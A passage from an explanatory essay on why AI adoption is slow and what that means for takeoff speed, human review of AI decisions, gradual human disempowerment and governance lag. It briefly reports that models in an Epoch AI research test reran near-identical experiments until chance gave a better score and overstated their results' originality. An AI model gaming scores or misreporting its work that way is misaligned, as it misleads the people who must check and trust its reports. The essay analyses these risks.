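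The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who caught many of the faulty risk scores, are better evidence for the defenders of human approval. These workers had access to the original records and experience of working without a score. A law that guaranteed reviewers both would probably do more good than one that only guaranteed them a veto.

A human reviewer can be valuable for reasons other than catching errors. A family that loses its benefits can ask an official to explain the decision and reconsider it. An official can also refuse to carry out an order that is cruel but contains no mistake. The veto formula doesn't include either of these.

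### Losing control one approval at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about what happens when organizations stop asking for human approval because it is slow. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could remove that need. A company that insists on strict human oversight will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and may go out of business. Countries face similar pressure from their rivals.

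As AI takes over more of the work, institutions have less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, which can more easily ignore their citizens. One institution might not correct another, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence governments. If a government distributes the wealth from AI, its citizens come to depend on it while it no longer depends on them. In the worst case, people permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, even if no AI tries to seize power.

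Every step on this path could pass the veto test. A company with modest stakes and a 99.9% accurate advisor is right to drop human approval if it considers only its own errors. But the formula leaves out the influence people lose when thousands of organizations make the same choice. Each company causes little of that loss and has little reason to prevent it.

Keeping a formal right of approval would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians may still officially make decisions while asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A minister who signs every bill an AI drafts has a veto but never uses it. To detect this change early, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI mostly makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Tracking how often human reviewers change a decision would also help,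 though a low figure could simply mean the advice is good.

The argument is mostly theoretical. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume that technology will keep advancing while people gradually lose influence. If failing institutions disrupted research and chip supplies, progress could stall before people lost control. Organizations are slow to adopt even simple improvements, which suggests that many will hand over decisions to AI later than one would expect from competition alone. However, a government that waits too long may adopt AI in a rush.

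Programmers are among the first people to stop approving each step, but they still supervise to some extent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of this coding agent let it work alone for long periods but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. The longest sessions ran for more than 40 minutes. The Decoder's account of the same study emphasizes that experienced users did not intervene much more often. Neither account shows whether users interrupted the agent at the right moments.

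### Choosing what to review

An organization can apply the veto formula to each type of decision and require human approval only when the advisor is likely to be wrong or an error would be very harmful.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 99% of them right. In 950 routine decisions, a good one brings $100 and a bad one costs $500. In the other 50, which are more serious, a good one brings $1,000 and a bad one costs $100,000. The harm from a bad decision is therefore 5 times the benefit of a good one in routine cases and 100 times in serious ones. If a reviewer blocks 10% of good decisions and catches half of the bad ones, review is worthwhile only when the harm is more than about 20 times the benefit, so this person should review only the serious decisions. The table compares several arrangements, excluding the cost of the reviewers' time.

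| What people review | Good decisions blocked | Bad decisions caught | Average net benefit per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | $89,000 |
| All 1,000 decisions | 10% | 50% | $102,000 |
| All 1,000, but the reviewer is tired | 10% | 20% | $85,000 |
| The 50 serious decisions | 10% | 50% | $109,000 |
| The 50 serious decisions, with more time for each | 5% | 80% | $126,000 |

Having a tired reviewer check every decision is worse than having no review at all. The biggest gain comes from giving the reviewer more time for important decisions.

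Another design lets the AI decide when it is confident and sends uncertain cases to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that this was the best policy, and that showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing to the benefit. People also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so they would have been poor reviewers of those cases. But an AI can be confidently wrong, so a hospital should still have someone check a confident recommendation to amputate. The Swedish breast cancer trial reduced this risk by having at least one radiologist read every scan.

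Reversible decisions can often go ahead before anyone reviews them. A clinic can let an AI book appointments and correct the mistakes in the evening, so patients whose bookings are right don't have to wait for a review. But it can't take back a drug that a patient has swallowed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having agents stop for explicit approval only before consequential steps, and letting people review related actions as a batch. Software can check whatever doesn't require judgment. Reviewing whole plans may also lead people to think more carefully than reviewing single steps, since users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected its plans far more often than its individual requests.

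All these designs depend on sorting the cases correctly. If the AI decides which cases are serious, it can mislabel a dangerous one as routine, and nobody will look at it. Fixed rules, such as requiring approval for any deletion of records or any payment above a certain amount, are safer. An organization should also check a random sample of the routine decisions. With 20 checks a week and a reviewer who catches half of the errors, it would probably notice a jump in the error rate from 1% to 10% within a month, because the reviewer would catch about one error a week, but a rise from 1% to 2% could go unnoticed for a year.

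Many small, reversible decisions can add up to an irreversible change. A company can take a task back from an AI, but not after the last employee who knew how to do it has retired. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that staff regularly do some of their work without AI. Companies under competitive pressure will be tempted to cut this practice first, because it slows work every week and helps only when the AI fails.

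## What slow adoption means for takeoff speed

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. The term can refer to capability, such as the time between the first AI that helps with most research and the first that outperforms every researcher, or to economic effect. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be much faster than current growth. Output now takes more than 20 years to double, and doubling in four would require growth of about 19% a year.

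Takeoff could be fast in capability and slow in economic effect. That would happen if AI surpassed every human expert next year, but ministries still took three years to change a rule and doctors still dismissed most alerts. The argument for expecting something like this has three premises:

- most of AI's benefits depend on decisions by people outside the AI companies
- nobody can make those people decide much faster
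- there are few ways to get the benefits without them

### How one slow step limits the rest

A *weak link* is a step that limits the output of a whole process however good the other steps become. Suppose a company takes 100 days to decide whether to build a factory, with analysts spending 60 days on the plan and managers and lawyers then spending 40 approving it. If AI made the analysis ten times faster, the decision would take 46 days. Making the analysis instant would save only six more days, leaving the whole process 2.5 times faster than it was originally. Halving the approval time would save another 20 days.

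Faster analysis can also create a queue. If managers can consider 12 plans a month, they keep up with analysts who finish 10. If AI lets the analysts finish 50, the managers consider two more plans a month than before, and the queue grows by 38 a month.

Something similar seems to be happening in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. In a rough calculation where programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, a 30% rise in releases implies that coding had been about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little, in which case the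 later steps explain less of the gap.

Scientists report a similar backlog. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These are self-reports, but they support the paper's conclusion that the bottleneck moves to testing and checking.

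A longer list of ideas can still help if someone can tell which ones are promising. Imagine a laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a year, in a field where one in ten is right. A list of 20 hypotheses contains about two that are right, and a list of 100 contains about ten. If AI ranked the longer list perfectly, the laboratory could make all of those discoveries in a year. If nobody could tell the good ideas from the bad, the laboratory would average one discovery a year with either list.

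### A model of the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use weak links to forecast growth. They model the economy as a fixed set of essential tasks. People or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to a machine as soon as that becomes cheaper. How much a slow task limits total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If *σ* is 0, total output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. If it is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3.

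They first ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*). The table gives the result for software (about 2% of American output), cognitive work (which they put at a third), and almost all tasks.

| What AI does infinitely well | Output if *σ* is 0.3 | If *σ* is 0.5 | If *σ* is 0.75 |
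|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times today's | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all work | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With *σ* at 0.3, infinitely good cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. But in this calculation, the people whose work AI has taken over stay idle. If they and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output would rise by about 78%. Few accountants could become electricians that easily, but some would make the switch, and more would over time.

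Jones and Tonetti's full model lets people move between tasks and includes a feedback loop, in which research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They base its numbers on American history, in which machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Better machines therefore helped mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them.

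The table shows two futures. In one, machines keep improving at the rate typical of private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | As in private business | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
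| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

Infinite income in the model means only that growth gets faster until the model no longer applies. In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its old rate. Whether 3% of tasks always need people makes no visible difference in that scenario for 75 years, because machines have so many other tasks left to take over.

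The share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year determines which future follows. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, growth eventually explodes if this share is above about 1.75%. They estimate the share at 1.7% for private business and 4% for computers. To estimate how much firms had automated, they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge when machines had taken them over, a method they call heroic. If the 1.7% estimate is a tenth of a percentage point too low, growth in the slower future would eventually explode instead of staying steady. The error would matter much less over the next few decades, because growth changes slowly near the threshold.

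This model doesn't directly include any of the obstacles to AI advice. Its firms automate a task as soon as doing so becomes cheaper, unlike the soccer-ball makers of Sialkot, who left a profitable die unused. That might make even the slower scenario too optimistic. But the historical data behind the model's numbers already reflects decades of managers being slow to buy machines, so the model is too optimistic about adoption only if organizations adopt AI more slowly than they adopted earlier machines.

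*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to an earlier version of the model with several objections. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, but real companies would aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The model treats AI research like any other research, so it can't show AI improving itself. It also leaves out digital workers, which are copies of an AI that do human tasks and grow in number with investment. Its numbers come from decades when AI could do very little. The essay concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

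Digital workers are the most serious of these omissions. They could end a shortage of accountants within months, but they would do less to speed up decisions that only one person, such as a minister, is allowed to make. Similarly, a company will pay for research on a bottleneck that costs it money, but a licensing office loses nothing when applicants wait.

### The case for gradual change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is the best-known case for gradual change. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. Factories needed about 40 years to get much out of electric motors because owners had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays between invention and widespread use where mistakes are dangerous. They stress in *A guide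 to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). Government, health care and education are slow to change, and they take up more of people's spending as other things get cheaper. If AI transforms the rest of the economy, these slow sectors will therefore make up a growing share of the whole. Cowen guesses that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth. After 30 years, that would make people about 16% richer than they would otherwise be, which is close to the result in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario.

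Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will determine how fast society is transformed. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. Many people end the discussion there, but Kapoor and colleagues would go on to ask whether regulators could make trials faster.

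If a drug took four years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery would cut the total from 12 years to eight. Halving the testing time would save just as much without any AI, and doing both would cut the total to four years. As AI gets better at discovery, testing takes up a larger share of the total, so a society gains proportionally more from reforming its trials.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, replied to the original essay in 2025. It argued that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology and that professionals already use it widely. It cited a figure that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A reader pointed out that this came from a survey of doctors who already used language models, so it is weak evidence about doctors in general. Another reader asked what diffusion should mean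 and argued that the important delay for AI safety is between the arrival of capable AI agents and the moment when they control real processes. The reader gave the example of still having to sign documents in pen and fax them to satisfy offices that began using email four decades ago.

The two sides are partly measuring different things, personal use and institutional change. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a rash has adopted it, but the hospital's rules, staffing and budget have not changed. Personal use can spread in months because each person decides alone. It also changes less, although the advice can still reach patients through unofficial chats.

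### AI companies adopt their own tools first

AI companies are the clearest exception to the premise that AI's benefits depend on adoption by outsiders. Their staff understand a new model, can use it before anyone else, and don't need approval from an outside body such as a hospital board. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that every serious company in the AI race is trying to automate AI research and has little reason to automate other jobs yet, except to raise money. People in those jobs would then notice little until the companies began automating their work with much stronger systems.

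The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in the fall of 2026. METR's main estimates, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), are that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

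METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and the estimate is 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

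AI still can't do this research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a new way to train AI. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. After the researchers adjusted for how much its method slowed training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

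Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how original the results were. A person had to check everything, which is itself a bottleneck. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models a year older would have scored far worse.

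Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended work. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. METR's evidence is also consistent with this view, since most of it concerns tasks with clear answers. AI can speed up research a good deal by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions and judge the results.

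Weak links, the steps that AI doesn't speed up, limit how much faster a whole process can go. AI can't make a process 1.7 times as fast unless it speeds up steps that used to take at least 40% of the time. If AI eventually did 90% of the work in AI research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go ten times as fast. Jones and Tonetti would rightly call that a limit, but a decade of AI progress would still fit into a year. Weak links can therefore keep growth modest in the wider economy and still allow a very fast takeoff in AI capability.

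AI companies depend on outsiders for chips, electricity and money. If customers found little use for the products, investors might stop paying for larger models, and slow adoption would then slow progress in AI capabilities too. So far this effect has been weak, because companies can sell a lot of AI to people who use it for writing and coding without changing how their organizations make decisions.

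### Hurrying slow organizations, or replacing them

Most workplaces can speed up uptake. Coaching helped at Penda's clinics, and a clearer screen helped at Zara. A very capable AI could do much of this work, for example by coaching each employee and redesigning forms that people don't fill in properly.

But somebody in charge has to want the change, and the cities that dropped their own successful letters didn't want it enough to arrange the mailing. The gain is also limited. An organization that raises its uptake from 40% to 80% doubles its benefit from a given advisor, but it can't double it again that way because uptake can't exceed 100%. Coaching also can't shorten a legal notice period or an election campaign. The premise holds best for laws and for decisions that need the consent of several rival groups.

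Companies that won't change may lose to new ones that have no old routine to give up. How long this takes depends on how fast the new firms grow. If they start with 1% of a market and their share grows by half each year, they will have half the market in about ten years. If their share doubles each year, they will need less than six. Either would be faster than the 15 years or more that medical practices have taken to reach half of patients. An AI that could do most of a firm's work would make new firms cheaper to start, and their owners could give tasks to AI from the beginning instead of persuading staff to accept its advice.

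New organizations can replace slow ones only where they are allowed to enter. Nobody can set up a rival tax authority or supreme court. Even an efficient new drug company has to run clinical trials, and a new law firm still has to wait for a court date. Competition between countries can help a little, since a country that approved safe drugs sooner would attract companies and embarrass its neighbors. But the effect would take years to reach patients.

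New firms could therefore transform retail, software and much of office work within a decade while hospitals, schools and ministries changed slowly. Spending would then shift toward the slow sectors, as Cowen expects, and overall growth would look disappointing despite the transformation of the fast ones.

### Why change could look abrupt

Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that the later effects will be gradual. In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that regulation and other friction would keep early AI from having much effect on economic output, so change would look abrupt once AI became too powerful for this friction to hold back.

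The invented dates below show how steady progress could produce a jump. Each new system is easier to put to use than the last.

| AI system ready in | Years needed to put it to use | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12 | 2038 |
| 2028 | 9 | 2037 |
| 2030 | 5 | 2035 |
| 2032 | 2 | 2034 |

When adoption is slow, the first AI system to reach users is the newest one. A hospital that begins installing the 2026 system will abandon it for the 2032 one, so its patients will see no benefit for eight years and then get all the progress at once.

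Christiano had already considered this possibility in *Takeoff speeds*, where he called it the sonic boom argument. He answers that organizations can trade quality for speed. Much of the time it takes to install a system goes into making it more useful, so a hospital that needs 12 years to use the 2026 system fully could use a cruder version within three. Even a crude version would be valuable, so competition would push people to accept it, and the economy would show the effects of each generation of AI before the next one arrived. Christiano also sees no reason why the time needed to put AI to use should suddenly fall from long to short, and he expects systems that take an intermediate time to come in between.

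This is convincing for obstacles that people can overcome gradually, such as poor data or missing skills. A radiology department can start with the easiest scans. It is less convincing for all-or-nothing obstacles. If the law requires a doctor's signature on every prescription, an AI that is almost good enough to work alone has the same legal status as a poor one, and its effect could jump on the day the law changes. Organizations may also fail to adopt a crude version that would benefit them.

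The economic data of 2026 fit both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views of takeoff speed. Businesses are adopting AI, but most executives see no effect on productivity. Christiano's view allows for this as an early stage of a gradual rise, while Yudkowsky's view would explain it as the result of friction. If growth rose well above its historical rate while AI still depended on people for most decisions, that would favor Christiano's view.

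Economic output is a poor early warning of advances in AI, because their effects may appear there last. A finance minister who waits for AI to show up in the growth figures before taking it seriously may therefore react late. Direct tests of capability, such as METR's and Epoch AI's, would show a change sooner.

### Benefits need every link, but harm may need only one

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks. A benefit arrives only if every step in a process works, but breaking one step may be enough to do damage. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering can't cure a disease without laboratories, trials and doctors, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

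Suppose a process has ten essential steps, each with a 90% chance of working. The chance that all ten work is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Now suppose a payment system has ten essential parts, each with a 10% chance of failing under attack. The chance that at least one fails is about 65%.

Attackers also avoid most of the obstacles that slow adoption. A criminal who gets good advice from an AI doesn't need a committee's approval, has no professional license to lose and doesn't have to persuade a patient to take medication. A criminal can start using AI for fraud in an afternoon, while a bank that wants to use AI against fraud has to buy it through its procurement department.

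The asymmetry has limits, because many attacks are also chains of steps that must all succeed. If an attack needs five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, it succeeds about 3% of the time. AI that made one step certain would only double that, to about 6%. Steps that involve equipment, materials or accomplices may be hard for AI to help with. A purely software attack has fewer such steps, so Jones's point applies most directly there.

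Defenders can also stop a single failure from bringing down the whole system. If each of the ten parts of the payment system had an independent backup with the same 10% chance of failing, a part and its backup would both fail only 1% of the time. The chance that the system went down would then fall from 65% to about 10%. Kapoor and colleagues, who argue for this kind of defense, call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risks and want it to become central, alongside work on making the AI itself behave well.

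Organizations may also be slow to invest in resilience, however. Each bank, hospital and laboratory has to decide to pay for backups against an attack that may never come, and people rarely get credit for preventing an outage. If organizations adopt defenses as slowly as they have adopted other proven practices, AI could raise the risk of harm years before they are ready, even if AI is just as useful for defense as for attack.

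### If governments are the last to use the advice

AI companies are among the fastest users of new AI, adopting it within days. The governments that need advice on making those companies' AI safe are among the slowest, and may take years. Better advice alone may not close the gap. Suppose a government needs 18 months to turn a warning into a rule, with six for analysis and 12 for consultation, drafting and votes. The rule is then 18 months out of date when it takes effect. If AI makes the analysis instant but also doubles the pace of AI research, the rule takes only 12 months, but research advances in that time as much as it would have in 24 months at the old pace. To be no further behind than before, the government would have to finish the rule within nine months.

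Even outside experts with unusual access need time to assess an AI company's models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, more than seven months of progress at the old pace would happen in that time. When the review came out, no government had begun to consider how to respond to the finding.

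This weakens the hope that AI advisors will arrive just in time to help governments through a fast takeoff. A tool that arrives a few months earlier, as Forethought hopes, helps only if the government can act on what it learns in those months. Agreeing on a response in advance, as happened with the floods in Bangladesh, is more promising. A government can decide who may order a company to stop a dangerous test, and pass a law that triggers an inspection, without another vote, when a measured result crosses a threshold. But a badly chosen threshold could stop harmless work, and a company that controls the evidence could keep its results just below it. The redactions in METR's assessment show why inspectors would need their own access to the data.

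Another option is to direct safety advice to the AI companies, which can act on it at once. For example, a company that learns that its model misbehaves can change the model the same week. But a company's interests differ from the public's, and it is most likely to ignore advice that would make it lose its lead over its rivals.

Slow adoption also affects the case for slowing AI development. In the company whose managers could consider 12 plans a month while 38 piled up, the analysts could take a month off without holding up the managers. Likewise, if hospitals and ministries are still years from using the AI that already exists, delaying the next model by six months may do them very little harm. The harm would be greater for fast users, such as programmers and mathematicians, and for anyone whose illness only a better model could help to cure. It would also be greater if the next model were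 much easier to put to use, since a delay would then prolong the bottleneck. And a country that delays alone may fall behind one that does not. But people who expect the benefits of AI to arrive slowly can't also claim that a short pause would forfeit all of its distant benefits.
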